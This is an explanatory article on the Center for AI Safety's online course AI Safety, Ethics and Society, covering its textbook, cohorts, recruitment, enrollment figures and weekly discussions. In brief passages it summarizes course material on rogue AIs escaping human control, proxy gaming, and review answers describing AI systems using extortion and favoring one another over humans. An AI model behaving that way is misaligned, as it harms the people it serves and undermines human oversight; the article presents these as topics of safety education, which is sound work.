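# The AI Safety, Ethics and Society online course: cohorts, participants and completion

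## The Center for AI Safety and the origin of the course

AI Safety, Ethics and Society is a free online course on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what researchers, companies and governments can do about them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched it in 2024 with 240 participants. Over thirteen weeks, they read a textbook by the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, discussed it in small groups and finished with a project of their own. Anyone can read the textbook alone or take a shorter, self-paced version of the course that CAIS later put on Coursera.

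### CAIS and its idea of AI safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, describes its mission as reducing risks from AI that are large enough to affect whole societies. CAIS does research, lobbies for safety standards, and does field-building, which means bringing new people into AI safety and giving those already in the field the resources they need to work. For example, it gives researchers access to a large computing cluster, and in 2023 it hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. The course is also a field-building project.

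Outside the field, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is best known for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023. According to the statement, the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

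"AI safety" generally covers the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. But in the course's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks mostly sets aside misinformation, privacy breaches, environmental damage and several other present harms because he thinks other writers already cover them well. He concentrates on new dangers from advanced systems that would be severe, widespread and in some cases irreversible. The causes he considers include badly designed systems, companies that cut corners to beat rivals, arms races between states, and laboratories with poor safety cultures. Participants therefore spend more time on people and institutions than on software.

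### The textbook

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) planned the book and the course together. In *AISN #28* (2023), a year-end issue of its newsletter, CAIS said it expected an academic press to publish the book in early 2024, and it was already collecting names for a free course. The free online text appeared in 2024, in time for the course. CAIS reported in *AISN #45* (2024) that Taylor & Francis had published the printed book in December 2024 under its CRC Press imprint. The German bookseller Schweitzer lists Hendrycks's hardcover at 544 pages, with a publication date of December 31, which would explain why the copyright page gives 2025. CAIS had scheduled the first run of the course to end that October, so participants had to use the online version. Hendrycks still offers the whole text free on the book's website, and there is now also an audiobook.

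The book has three parts and eight chapters. The first part, AI and Societal-Scale Risks, opens with an informal survey of these risks, which Hendrycks sorts into malicious use, races between companies or armies, failures inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. The second chapter explains how current AI systems work, without much mathematics.

Part two, Safety, starts with single AI systems and covers topics such as proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure stood for. Hendrycks then turns to safety engineering, which developed in hazardous industries. One example is the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defense has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The last chapter treats AI systems, and the societies that use them, as complex systems, whose behavior is hard to predict from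 their parts and in which well-meant interventions can go wrong.

The third part, Ethics and Society, is the longest, at over two-fifths of the main text. Its first chapter is about which values an AI system should serve, and covers law, fairness, economics, theories of wellbeing and how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The next uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to show how developers can end up racing even if they would all prefer to be careful. The last chapter covers governance, from the legal structure of AI companies to treaties and control over the supply of AI chips.

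Hendrycks does not assume that readers have studied AI or philosophy. The book uses formulas in a few places, but he tells readers that they can follow the main points without them. He also says they can choose which chapters to read. Chapters 2 and 3, which deal most directly with machine learning, fill about a quarter of the main text.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter promotes the book as the first comprehensive textbook on AI safety for people outside machine learning, though Hendrycks writes in the introduction that he did not set out to produce a definitive guide. In an endorsement printed at the front, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls the book the fullest exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks and says it is worth reading even for those who disagree with some of the arguments. The book introduces the field but also argues for a view of what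 matters most in it, so people who take the course are taught that view along with the concepts.

### What CAIS taught before

By then, CAIS had been teaching for two years, but only people with technical ambitions. In the summer of 2022 it ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week, nearly full-time program whose students were mostly undergraduates. ("ML" is machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.) Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, counted 63 graduates in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (2022). His account of what worked and what did not is franker than anything CAIS has published on the later course.

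Weeks six to eight of that program used Introduction to ML Safety, a set of lectures, readings and assignments that Hendrycks had designed. In September 2022 CAIS began offering this material as a separate eight-week online course. Applicants needed a background in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots and image generators. They also needed multivariate calculus and either linear algebra or statistics.

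The material suited those requirements. Participants studied robustness (whether a system still behaves acceptably when given strange or hostile inputs), monitoring (how to detect hidden or unexpected behavior), and alignment (which in this course meant reducing the hazards that come from a model's own goals). A unit on systemic safety covered uses of AI that could help society cope better with AI, such as defending computer networks. Some of the homework involved programming, including an assignment in which participants implemented methods for resisting adversarial attacks.

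CAIS also paid a stipend to people who finished. In the fall of 2022 it was $1,000, and only people eligible to work in the United States could receive it. CAIS said that five hours a week was a lot to ask and that it wanted to remove financial barriers. For the spring of 2023 it cut the stipend to $500, which lowered the pay from $25 to $12.50 an hour for people working the minimum of five hours a week. That summer CAIS kept the stipend at $500 but raised the expected workload to five to ten hours a week in its call for applicants, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*. It referred people without a solid grounding in deep learning to university courses they could take first.

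The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in its newsletter for 2023 that the year's two online cohorts, presumably the spring and summer runs, "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and engineers to AI safety. "Onboarded" could mean enrolled, finished or something in between, and CAIS gave no separate number for those who received a stipend. By this rough count, the first run of the new course took in more than twice as many people as the two cohorts combined.

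### What the new course changed

The table sets the older course beside the new one as CAIS announced it in 2024.

| | Introduction to ML Safety, 2022–23 | AI Safety, Ethics and Society, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 8 weeks | 9 weeks of discussion, then a 4-week project |
| Hours a week | At least 5; 5 to 10 by summer 2023 | About 5 |
| Prerequisites | Deep learning, multivariate calculus, and linear algebra or statistics | No technical knowledge of AI |
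| Subject | Technical research on making machine learning systems safe | AI risk, safety engineering, ethics, game theory, governance |
| Participants' work | Lectures, readings, written and programming assignments, discussion | Readings, lecture videos, discussion, a personal project |
| Payment for finishing | $1,000, later $500, if eligible | None announced |

The two courses differed most in their prerequisites. A lawyer or civil servant would have needed about a year of preparation for the older course but could start the new one at once. The total workload changed less than the length of the course. Thirteen weeks at five hours a week come to 65 hours, if the estimate also holds for the project weeks, compared with 40 to 80 hours for the summer 2023 run of Introduction to ML Safety. Participants now had to keep going for three months instead of two, and there was no longer a check at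 the end.

The new course keeps much of the older syllabus in condensed form. Monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety were four units of Introduction to ML Safety and are now headings in the textbook's chapter on single AI systems. How engineers analyze hazards and accidents, the topic of another unit in the older course, now has its own chapter. The new course goes well beyond the old one in its coverage of economics, bargaining theory and governance.

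The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes both courses in *CAIS Field Building*, a list of its projects, and describes AI Safety, Ethics and Society there as a non-technical introduction. It did not present the new course as a replacement for the earlier one.

### What CAIS said the course was for

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave its reasons for creating the textbook and course in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the announcement that launched both. Its main argument was that safe AI is "more than just a machine learning problem". The danger depends partly on what developers, policymakers and militaries do and how they respond to one another, so a person who understands only the technology will miss much of the risk. No single text had combined the disciplines needed to understand these risks, and CAIS offered the book to fill that gap. Much of the material, including game theory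 and the study of international relations, is older than modern AI. CAIS chose it because it had been tested for decades and, CAIS hoped, would remain useful as the technology and its risks changed.

In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety promised students and professionals an understanding of the core challenges in making powerful AI systems safe, ethical and beneficial. It said the course would particularly help people who wanted to know how they could contribute, through research or in other careers. A participant who finishes the reading can gain that understanding and still return to an unrelated job. Whether the course helped people contribute is much harder to find out, because it depends on what they do in the months and years afterward.

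By 2025 CAIS was putting more weight on getting more experts in relevant fields to apply their skills to AI safety. Edson (2025) described the course as a way to do this in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, an appeal to political scientists on behalf of CAIS. This description implies that the ideal participant already has a profession, and that the course succeeds when that person applies their professional expertise to AI.

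### Cohorts, groups, facilitators and projects

A cohort, as CAIS usually uses the word, is everyone enrolled in one dated run of the course. The "Winter 2025 cohort" for which Edson was recruiting, for example, meant everyone who would take the course between November 3, 2025 and February 1, 2026. Other providers often use the word for a much smaller group. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, opens its AI Alignment course with a session in which participants get to know "other members of your cohort", meaning the handful of people in the same discussion. The *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week program with a similar design, has cohorts of four to eight fellows plus a facilitator. CAIS itself used "cohort" for a single discussion section when it recruited facilitators for the spring 2023 run of Introduction to ML Safety. Cohort sizes can therefore be compared across programs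 only when the word has the same meaning, since a course with a cohort of 240 may be about the same size as one with cohorts of six.

Participants in the CAIS course meet in small discussion groups to talk over the week's reading. A facilitator leads each group and keeps the conversation going and on topic, but does not lecture.

CAIS had learned the value of facilitators from ML Safety Scholars in 2022, which had too few teaching assistants to give each small group its own. The assistants instead split students into online breakout rooms and moved between them. Some students reported that the others in their room often had their cameras off and that they had nobody to talk to. Woodside thought the sessions had not gone well and decided to hold future ones only with a designated facilitator. For Introduction to ML Safety that autumn, CAIS recruited facilitators with a strong background in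 both deep learning and AI safety and paid them about $30 an hour.

Participants spend the last four weeks of the course, the project phase, producing a piece of work of their own. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety suggested a brief research exercise on a relevant topic as one option, and said the project should extend participants' knowledge and support their next steps. The idea of a project also goes back to ML Safety Scholars, where the final project was optional and students who skipped it received $500 less.

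## Recruitment, cohorts and enrollment

### Whom CAIS wanted

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set few conditions for joining the course, though participants needed five free hours a week. In its 2024 announcement, it invited students and professionals, with or without a technical background, and said they could take the course alongside a job or a degree. On the course website, Hendrycks describes the audience more broadly, as "students, practitioners and others" who want to understand the issues better.

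The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sounded more selective when it recruited for spring 2025. In *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, sent in late January, it wrote of bringing together "exceptional participants from diverse disciplines and countries". This is consistent with the earlier description of a course that requires no technical knowledge, but it suggests that CAIS expected to turn some people away. CAIS also said participants would learn to address problems such as non-state groups misusing AI and international competition weakening safety standards. Governments have to deal with both problems at least as much as engineers do, so a civil servant could reasonably have taken the notice as an invitation.

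### Where CAIS looked for applicants

The most targeted known appeals went to political scientists. On May 17, 2025, Edson, a program associate at CAIS, wrote to the European Political Science Association's mailing list to recruit academics and professionals in political science and international relations for the summer cohort. Edson argued that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between states and threaten peace, and that people with this expertise were well placed to shape international norms. Edson also cited Hendrycks's credentials as an adviser to the AI companies xAI and Scale AI and as the creator of MMLU, a widely used test of AI models. On October 3, Edson sent the list almost the same text for the winter cohort.

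The association's members are mainly academics. Some readers of its list may work in foreign ministries or think tanks, but the list is an indirect way to reach them.

There is no known comparable appeal to economists, lawyers, philosophers or government staff. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) may still have made some, because an email to a ministry or a law faculty would normally leave no public trace, whereas the political scientists' list has a public archive. *Take Action*, a CAIS page on the course website that suggests ways to get involved, mentions a small but growing community of philosophers and legal scholars who work on AI safety. It adds that careers in technical research and policy are currently the most developed. This might encourage a philosopher who was already interested, but it is not really a recruitment appeal.

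CAIS did seek out economists and lawyers for a different program, its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026). It offered scholars in economics, law, international relations and neighboring fields three funded months in San Francisco to do research of their own choosing. The fellowship suits people who are ready to do research on AI, so a lawyer who wanted an introduction to the subject in the evenings would have needed the course.

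Other notices reached people who were probably already interested in AI safety. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentioned each of the first three runs in his weekly open threads. In *Open Thread 329*, from May 2024, he advertised two summer camps for teenagers and young adults, then offered the course to readers "unlucky enough to be an adult". He warned them that the course, though virtual, had group sessions and graded projects.

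Alexander recommended the course when he announced its spring 2025 run in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 366*. He said he had seen a decent number of people get into the field through courses like this one, which in his view do not fully prepare anyone but teach people enough to know where to go next. He also pointed out that readers could simply download the textbook. He gave the summer run a single line in *Open Thread 383* (2025), four days before applications closed. The same thread advertised grants for AI research and two Berkeley conferences popular with people who worry about AI, which gives some idea of the readership.

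National groups also helped recruit participants. In May 2024, AI Safety Türkiye's *Newsletter 1* carried the call for the first cohort, alongside notices for BlueDot Impact's technical course and the group's own five-week program on AI governance. Readers could therefore compare several free courses, and had presumably subscribed because they were interested in AI safety.

The largest known recruitment channel for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was its own newsletter. CAIS reported more than 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year earlier. That is a hundred times the size of the first cohort, so CAIS could have filled the spring course from the newsletter alone if one subscriber in a hundred had joined. CAIS also emailed political scientists to recruit outside its usual circle, but it has not published how applicants heard about the course, so it is unclear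 how many people it recruited that way.

### Applying

People applied through an online form, often at short notice. Edson first wrote to the political scientists 13 days before the summer deadline, and in October gave them only a week. Readers who learned of the spring 2025 run from the January newsletter had two weeks at most. This may have affected who applied. Someone who already meant to take a course on AI safety can apply in an evening, but someone new to the subject, with a full-time job and perhaps an employer to ask, may need longer before committing to three months.

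For spring 2025, the Center for AI Safety set a priority application deadline of January 31 and a final deadline of February 5. It did not explain the benefit of applying early in the newsletter, but in similar programs early applicants usually get an earlier answer or a better chance of a place.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) closed the course's application form between runs. A reader commenting on its *AI Safety Newsletter #54*, from May 2025, wrote that they had clicked "apply" and seen the word "closed", and asked when the course would reopen. The reader may have tried just before the summer application window opened or some time after it shut, but either way CAIS was still linking to the course from its newsletter while applications were closed.

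After applications closed for the first cohort, CAIS allowed itself at least a month to choose participants and form discussion groups. It had two weeks to do this for the spring 2025 cohort and a little over three weeks for each of the next two.

CAIS has published neither its selection criteria nor an acceptance rate. Introduction to ML Safety required applicants to know deep learning and calculus, but the new course did not. If CAIS turned any applicants away, it must have judged them on something else, possibly motivation, professional experience or a plausible plan for using the course. Places were presumably limited, because each discussion group needed a facilitator.

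The missing acceptance rate makes it harder to judge how much the course influenced what participants did later. If CAIS accepted one applicant in ten, it may have picked people who would have entered AI safety anyway. Participants' later careers would be better evidence of the course's effect if CAIS accepted nearly everyone.

### The four known cohorts

CAIS is known to have recruited for four cohorts, and it reported enrollment only for the first.

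| Cohort | Dates | Application deadline | Length | Reported enrollment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | July to October 2024, as announced | May 31, 2024 | 13 weeks | 240 participants |
| Spring 2025 | February 19 to May 9, 2025 | January 31 (priority), February 5 (final) | 12 weeks | Not published |
| Summer 2025 | June 23 to September 14, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | 12 weeks | Not published |
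| Winter 2025 | November 3, 2025 to February 1, 2026 | October 10, 2025 | 13 weeks, by the calendar | Not published |

CAIS shortened the course by a week after the first run, which cut the total expected time from 65 hours to 60. The winter dates span 13 weeks again, probably because of a break over Christmas and New Year.

In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) scheduled the first cohort for July to October 2024. In its January 2025 newsletter, CAIS called the previous year's run the "fall" session and reported 240 participants. These are almost certainly the same run. In its review of 2024, CAIS mentioned launching one course and also gave the figure of 240, and two separate runs are unlikely to have had exactly the same number of participants.

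It is less clear why CAIS wrote "fall", since a 13-week course that runs from July to October takes place mostly in summer. CAIS may have postponed the start, or the writer may have named the session after the season in which it ended. The second explanation seems more likely, because CAIS never announced new dates and the sentence looks hurried (it reads "fall fall session"). Neither the review nor the newsletter gives the actual start and end dates, so they don't confirm that the course ran from July to October as planned.

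The dates for the 2025 cohorts are exact, though they also come from calls for applicants. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later honored the best projects from the spring and summer cohorts, so both certainly took place. The evidence for the winter cohort is weaker. It consists of Edson's October email and CAIS's list of field-building projects, which still had the course under "active" in December 2025, when the winter cohort should have been about halfway through.

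There is no sign of another cohort after that one ended in February 2026. In November 2026, the front page of the course website listed no dates for a new cohort and directed visitors to the self-paced version on Coursera. The headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* from June to November 2026 do not mention a new cohort either. The October 13 issue announced "a new introductory course on AI safety", but this was probably the Coursera course, which is titled Introduction to AI Safety.

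These headlines name only two or three items per issue, and a run announced in the spring of 2026 would have predated them, so a small or quietly advertised cohort is possible. CAIS has not announced an end to the facilitated course, and its home page still features it. Winter 2025 is best described as the last known cohort.

### What "240 participants" could mean

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it had "launched an online course with 240 participants", and a month later it wrote that the session had "included" that many. CAIS did not specify in either case whether it was counting the people it accepted, those who came to at least one discussion, or those who finished.

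The review's wording suggests that the 240 people were counted near the start, since a course is launched with the people who are about to take it. Woodside had also called the 63 students who completed CAIS's ML Safety Scholars program "graduates", and CAIS would have had good reason to use that word in a list of its achievements if 240 people had finished this course.

It is harder to tell whether CAIS was counting people it had accepted or people who attended. In the same review, it reported that 120 researchers had "registered" for a competition to design safety tests, which suggests that it used "participants" to mean people who took part. But one word in a year-end newsletter is weak evidence. The figure also divides evenly into groups of six, eight or ten, which might mean it was a planned number of places, but many round numbers do too.

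Considerably fewer people may have started or finished the course than were accepted, because participants lost no money by giving up a free place. If CAIS accepted 240 people, 200 started and 120 finished (the last two numbers are invented), the completion rate would be 50% of those accepted or 60% of those who started. The safest reading is that about 240 people had a place in the first cohort. It would be wrong to say that CAIS trained 240 people in 2024 if "trained" means that they finished the course.

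### The later figure of "1000+"

The Center for AI Safety has published one larger number since then. In November 2026, it described the course on its home page as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". It did not define the figure or say which years it covered.

A total of at least 1,000 is consistent with CAIS counting all four cohorts together. If the first cohort had 240 people, the other three would need to average at least 253 or so, which would mean enrollment held roughly steady. The total probably leaves out people who took only the Coursera version, because the home page lists that course separately.

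The figure is much less likely to be a count of people who finished. Four cohorts would have had to average over 250 finishers each, more than the entire reported size of the first, so the later cohorts would have had to be far larger. The figure could also include applicants or express a goal, since "training" might refer to work still under way. "Future AI safety leaders" expresses a hope about what participants will become and does not help establish how many there were. The figure therefore cannot fill in the missing cells of the table.

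### Who actually enrolled

CAIS has not published a breakdown of participants by occupation, country, age or previous knowledge of AI. Its phrase "diverse disciplines and countries" comes from a call for applicants and, even if accurate, does not show how many participants came from each discipline or country.

CAIS was more open about ML Safety Scholars. Woodside surveyed all the program's graduates in 2022 and found that 48% had already taken an online machine learning course and 26% had used machine learning in a job. 90% had some previous contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has brought many people into AI safety. About 29% had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory AI safety course, or a similar reading group.

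The newer course asked for much less technical knowledge, so its participants probably included more people from outside computing. But they may have been just as familiar with AI safety as participants in the earlier course, since most of the known notices went to subscribers of an AI safety newsletter, readers of a blog that often discusses AI risk, or followers of a national AI safety group. The only clear exception is the notice sent to the political scientists' mailing list.

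The evidence is weakest on policy staff, the officials and legislative aides who might use what they learned at work. At least a few probably enrolled, since CAIS taught governance, chose examples that concern governments and recruited among people who study international relations. These choices also suggest that CAIS designed the course partly for policy staff. But there is no public count of how many enrolled in any cohort, or of how many political scientists answered Edson's emails. Only CAIS could supply the figures needed to show that the course reached policy staff in significant numbers, perhaps from its application forms.

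## The weeks of reading and group discussion

### An ordinary week

Each week for about the first two months, participants read part of the textbook, watch a lecture video, and discuss both with a group online. The Center for AI Safety advertised a total of five hours a week for every cohort, but it has not published how long a meeting lasts or how much of the time goes to reading.

Nine weeks of discussion made up 45 of the 65 hours planned for the first run. The spring and summer runs of 2025 were a week shorter, at 60 hours, but still ended with four weeks of projects, according to *Featured Projects*, a page honoring the best projects on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) course website. CAIS therefore seems to have cut a week of discussion, leaving about eight weeks and 40 hours for the whole textbook.

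### Eight chapters in eight or nine weeks

The curriculum on the course website follows the book's order, so the 2025 schedule was probably one chapter a week, though CAIS did not say so in its calls for applicants. The 2024 course had one week more than that schedule would need. CAIS may have used it for an introductory meeting or to spread one of the longer chapters over two weeks.

The table gives each chapter's length, based on the page numbers in Hendrycks's table of contents. The reading times assume two minutes a page, which is reasonable for someone who rarely has to reread.

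| Order | Chapter | Pages | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | 1 h 36 min |
| 2 | Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 | 2 h 8 min |
| 3 | Single-Agent Safety | 61 | 2 h 2 min |
| 4 | Safety Engineering | 62 | 2 h 4 min |
| 5 | Complex Systems | 41 | 1 h 22 min |
| 6 | Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | 2 h 38 min |
| 7 | Collective Action Problems | 84 | 2 h 48 min |
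| 8 | Governance | 49 | 1 h 38 min |
| | Total | 488 | 16 h 16 min |

At this pace, even the longest chapter leaves more than two hours for the video and the meeting. But a participant who needs three minutes a page, perhaps because English is their second language or game theory is new to them, would spend over four hours on chapter 7. Chapters 6 and 7 make up a third of the book and come one after the other, late in the course. CAIS may have assigned only parts of them, since Hendrycks meant the book to be "skimmable".

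The first chapter partly previews later ones. Hendrycks loosely matches each of its four kinds of risk to a later chapter: rogue AIs to Single-Agent Safety, organizational failures to Safety Engineering, races to Collective Action Problems, and malicious use to Governance. Participants therefore read about each risk in the first week and the related theory some weeks later.

Because governance comes last, an official who joined to learn about regulation and treaties has to wait about two months for that chapter. Anyone who drops out halfway will have covered much of the safety material but little on ethics or politics. The advantage of this order is that governance is still fresh when participants start their projects. For people who want to go further, the website also has seven appendices on subjects such as moral philosophy and reinforcement learning (training an AI system by rewarding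 it for good results).

### A week on collective action problems

Chapter 7 is about how people, companies or states can each act sensibly and still produce a result that none of them wants. One of Hendrycks's first examples is a forest in northern California where the trees average more than 350 feet tall. Each tree has to be tall because its neighbors are. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get just as much sunlight and put much less into growing, but if only one tree stayed short, it would end up in the shade.

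Hendrycks then discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. Police question two suspects, Alice and Bob, in separate cells. Each gets one year in jail if both keep silent, or three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years.

The same game can describe two AI developers, A and B, who must each choose between careful and fast development. In the table below, Hendrycks's numbers are scores instead of years in jail. Zero is the best possible score and −8 the worst.

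| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −8, B: 0 |
| **A is fast** | A: 0, B: −8 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B is careful, A scores −1 by being careful and 0 by being fast. If B is fast, A scores −8 by being careful and −3 by being fast. Being fast is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

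B faces the same numbers and also chooses fast. Both end up with −3, although both could have had −1. A developer that switched to careful while its rival stayed fast would drop to −8. An outcome like this, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change, is a Nash equilibrium. It is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none.

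Hendrycks states the general rule in terms of a developer's score, which is *a* if both developers are careful, *b* if only that developer is careful, *c* if only that developer is fast and *d* if both are fast. Being fast is the dominant strategy whenever *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. The outcome is a trap only if both developers also prefer joint care to a race, so *a* > *d*. The numbers in the table satisfy all three conditions.

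Hendrycks sees a similar pattern in the release of the first AI chatbots. Some companies held theirs back because they worried about misinformation and other harms. Others released theirs early and won public attention and investment, and the cautious companies then hurried to catch up.

Whether real developers are in this position depends on the scores, and a discussion group could easily spend its whole meeting on them. A developer that believes a rushed system could cause a disaster might score being the only fast developer below both developers being careful. Then *c* < *a*, and it would be happy to stay careful as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Two developers could agree on the rules of the game but disagree about which game they are playing, because they score the outcomes differently.

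A government could also change the scores. In the story of the prisoners, Hendrycks adds a punishment worth three years for anyone who confesses, such as a criminal gang might impose. The same penalty on fast developers lowers the score for being fast alone from 0 to −3 and the score for a race from −3 to −6. Joint care is now stable, because being careful is the best reply to a careful rival. But a developer that expects its rival to be fast still does better by racing, scoring −6 instead of −8. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be more than five points to make careful development the better choice whatever the rival does.

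Hendrycks's other remedy is to make the players more altruistic, but even two altruists can end up racing if neither trusts the other. He argues that suspects who cared about each other's sentences as much as their own would cooperate, because that gives the lowest total jail time. In the developers' game, the two scores add up to −2 if both are careful, −6 if both are fast and −8 if only one is careful. An altruistic developer that expects its rival to be fast would therefore make the total worse by being careful. A reader working alone might well accept the book's argument, but a group can find the flaw if just one member adds up the scores.

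The rest of the game theory section makes the model more realistic. Developers release one system after another, so each can punish a rival that rushed last time or reward one that held back. In tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, the winner was often a simple strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Hendrycks warns that repetition does not guarantee cooperation. If both developers know which release will be the last, each will rush it, since the other can no longer retaliate. Neither then has a reason to hold back on the release before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

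With many players, the problem becomes free riding. Let *b* now stand for each player's share of the benefit when the others contribute to a common good, such as safety, and *c* for what a player gives up by contributing. If the others contribute, a player who also contributes gets *b* − *c*, and one who free rides gets *b*. If nobody else contributes, the scores are −*c* and 0. Free riding is better by *c* in both cases, provided one player's contribution hardly changes the total benefit.

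In another model in the chapter, companies compete for a prize by bidding the level of risk they will tolerate. The company that accepts the most risk wins, unless the catastrophe happens, and all the companies bear the risks that each has bid. Hendrycks reports that two equally informed rivals would each accept a 33% chance of an outcome as bad as the prize is good. He adds that if companies value winning about as much as survival, they might accept a one-in-three chance of existential catastrophe.

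He calls this a toy model and cites other work for the figure without deriving it. A participant who remembers only the 33% could easily mistake it for a forecast. It would help if the facilitator asked the group what the model assumes and, in particular, whether losing a race is really as bad for a company as the end of the world.

Game theory takes up less than half the chapter. Participants also read about why cooperation arises, why states sometimes fight when a bargain would leave both better off, and how natural selection might favor selfish AI systems. A group that discusses the payoff table thoroughly will probably not get to natural selection in one meeting.

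### The questions for the week

Hendrycks writes in the book's introduction that the website offers discussion questions, videos, slides and quizzes. The website also has review questions with answers that readers can show or hide. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes three review questions on *Game Theory*, the web page for this part of the chapter. One is why AI races might continue even if all parties agree that they risk catastrophe. The answer, as in the payoff table, is that a Nash equilibrium can be Pareto inefficient. CAIS also compares the problem to pollution and climate change, because the people who cause the harm seldom bear all of it.

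Another question is why AI systems might use extortion. CAIS answers that threats often work in repeated games, and that future systems could be unusually good at planning them. The third question is what a corporate race could do to the economy. In the answer, companies end up with an economy that humans can no longer control, in which AI systems make all the important decisions.

For the next part of the chapter, the Center for AI Safety's *Cooperation* asks readers to name two mechanisms that promote cooperation and explain how each could lead to bad behavior by AI systems. One answer is group selection, in which competition between groups leads members of the same group to help each other. AI systems that cooperated this way might favor one another over humans. This question is harder than the others because most people start out thinking cooperation is simply good.

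All these questions have expected answers, so they work better for checking the reading than for starting an argument. Someone studying alone can use them just as well. An open question, such as who could impose a penalty on a fast developer in another country, would give a group more to discuss. It is unclear how closely facilitators kept to the material on the website.

The chapter's opening page, the Center for AI Safety's *Collective Action Problems*, also lists eight works for further reading, from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 classic on military threats, to a 2025 report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The 2025 report shows that CAIS was still updating the course material after the first run. In the week with the longest chapter, five hours would leave no time for any of this extra reading.

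### Facilitators and groups

In the week on collective action, a facilitator might ask someone to explain the payoff table, encourage a participant who has said nothing to speak, or stop an argument about one AI company from taking up the whole meeting. The facilitator does not need expertise in all eight chapters, which few people would have.

At least one facilitator had a background in foreign policy. The ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), a list of people in a research program on AI safety and governance, includes Patrick Fitz, who facilitated the summer 2025 run of the course. Fitz had a master's degree in international affairs from Columbia University and had interned at the US State Department and the Treasury. While facilitating that summer, he also researched China's efforts to build its own machines for making advanced chips and took part in a program on national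 security law and AI.

The same list includes Chris Leong, who had helped build the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand and had facilitated courses for CAIS and another provider. The ERA Fellowship does not specify which CAIS course he facilitated, so it may have been the older, technical one.

Two people are too few to show how CAIS chose its facilitators. But Fitz's background is clearly different from the one required by Introduction to ML Safety, whose facilitators had to be strong in deep learning. A group discussing arms races may benefit more from a facilitator who has studied international relations than from a programmer.

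CAIS has not published how it selected or trained facilitators for this course, or whether it paid them. It calls the groups small but has not given their size. If all 240 participants in the first cohort joined a group, there would have been 40 groups of six, 30 of eight or 24 of ten. Some facilitators may have led more than one group.

### What the meetings add and what they cost

Anyone can read the textbook and watch the videos without joining the course, so until the project phase the meetings are most of what participants gain by enrolling. The simplest benefit is a deadline, which someone reading alone doesn't have. Participants who have to discuss a chapter at the next meeting will probably at least skim it beforehand.

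Meetings also expose people to disagreement, which matters in a course built on one author's book because a lone reader may not notice where Hendrycks's argument is weak. In a group from different fields, a political scientist might point out that some arms races have ended in treaties, and an engineer could explain what careful development would involve in practice. People who already agree with Hendrycks would gain much less from meeting with each other.

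The main difficulty for participants is having to attend meetings at a set time, though they may have been able to choose among several times. Edson advertised the course as "fully online and flexible", but only the reading is fully flexible. In summer, 9 a.m. in San Francisco is 6 p.m. in Paris, 9:30 p.m. in Delhi and 1 a.m. the next day in Tokyo. CAIS had to either group people by time zone, which makes the groups less international, or ask some of them to stay up late.

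CAIS also has to pay facilitators or rely on volunteers. Suppose that the first cohort had 30 groups and that each took two hours of a facilitator's time a week, including preparation (both figures are invented). Nine weeks of discussion would then take 540 hours. At the $30 an hour that CAIS paid facilitators of the older course in 2022, they would cost $16,200, or about $68 per participant. That is cheap for nine weeks of live teaching, but the total cost grows with every group, whereas a textbook or recorded lecture costs almost nothing more for another thousand users. Recruiting 30 reliable facilitators for each run may be harder than paying them.

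No participant or facilitator is known to have published an account of how the meetings went, and CAIS has not released any feedback from its cohorts. The closest evidence is from ML Safety Scholars in 2022, where students without a facilitator of their own sometimes ended up in silent breakout rooms. This suggests that a facilitator helps, but it does not show how much participants learn from a well-run meeting compared with another hour of reading.

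Discussion groups also have a small collective action problem. A participant who has not done the reading can still learn from those who have, but if enough people skip it, nobody learns much. Hendrycks uses a similar example in chapter 7, a group project in which some members leave the work to the rest. A facilitator can make free riding harder by asking everyone to speak, which is easier with six people than with ten.

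## The four-week project and the certificate

Participants spend the last four weeks on an individual project. At the advertised five hours a week, they have about 20 hours for it, which is enough for an essay, a policy memo or a small experiment.

### The assignment

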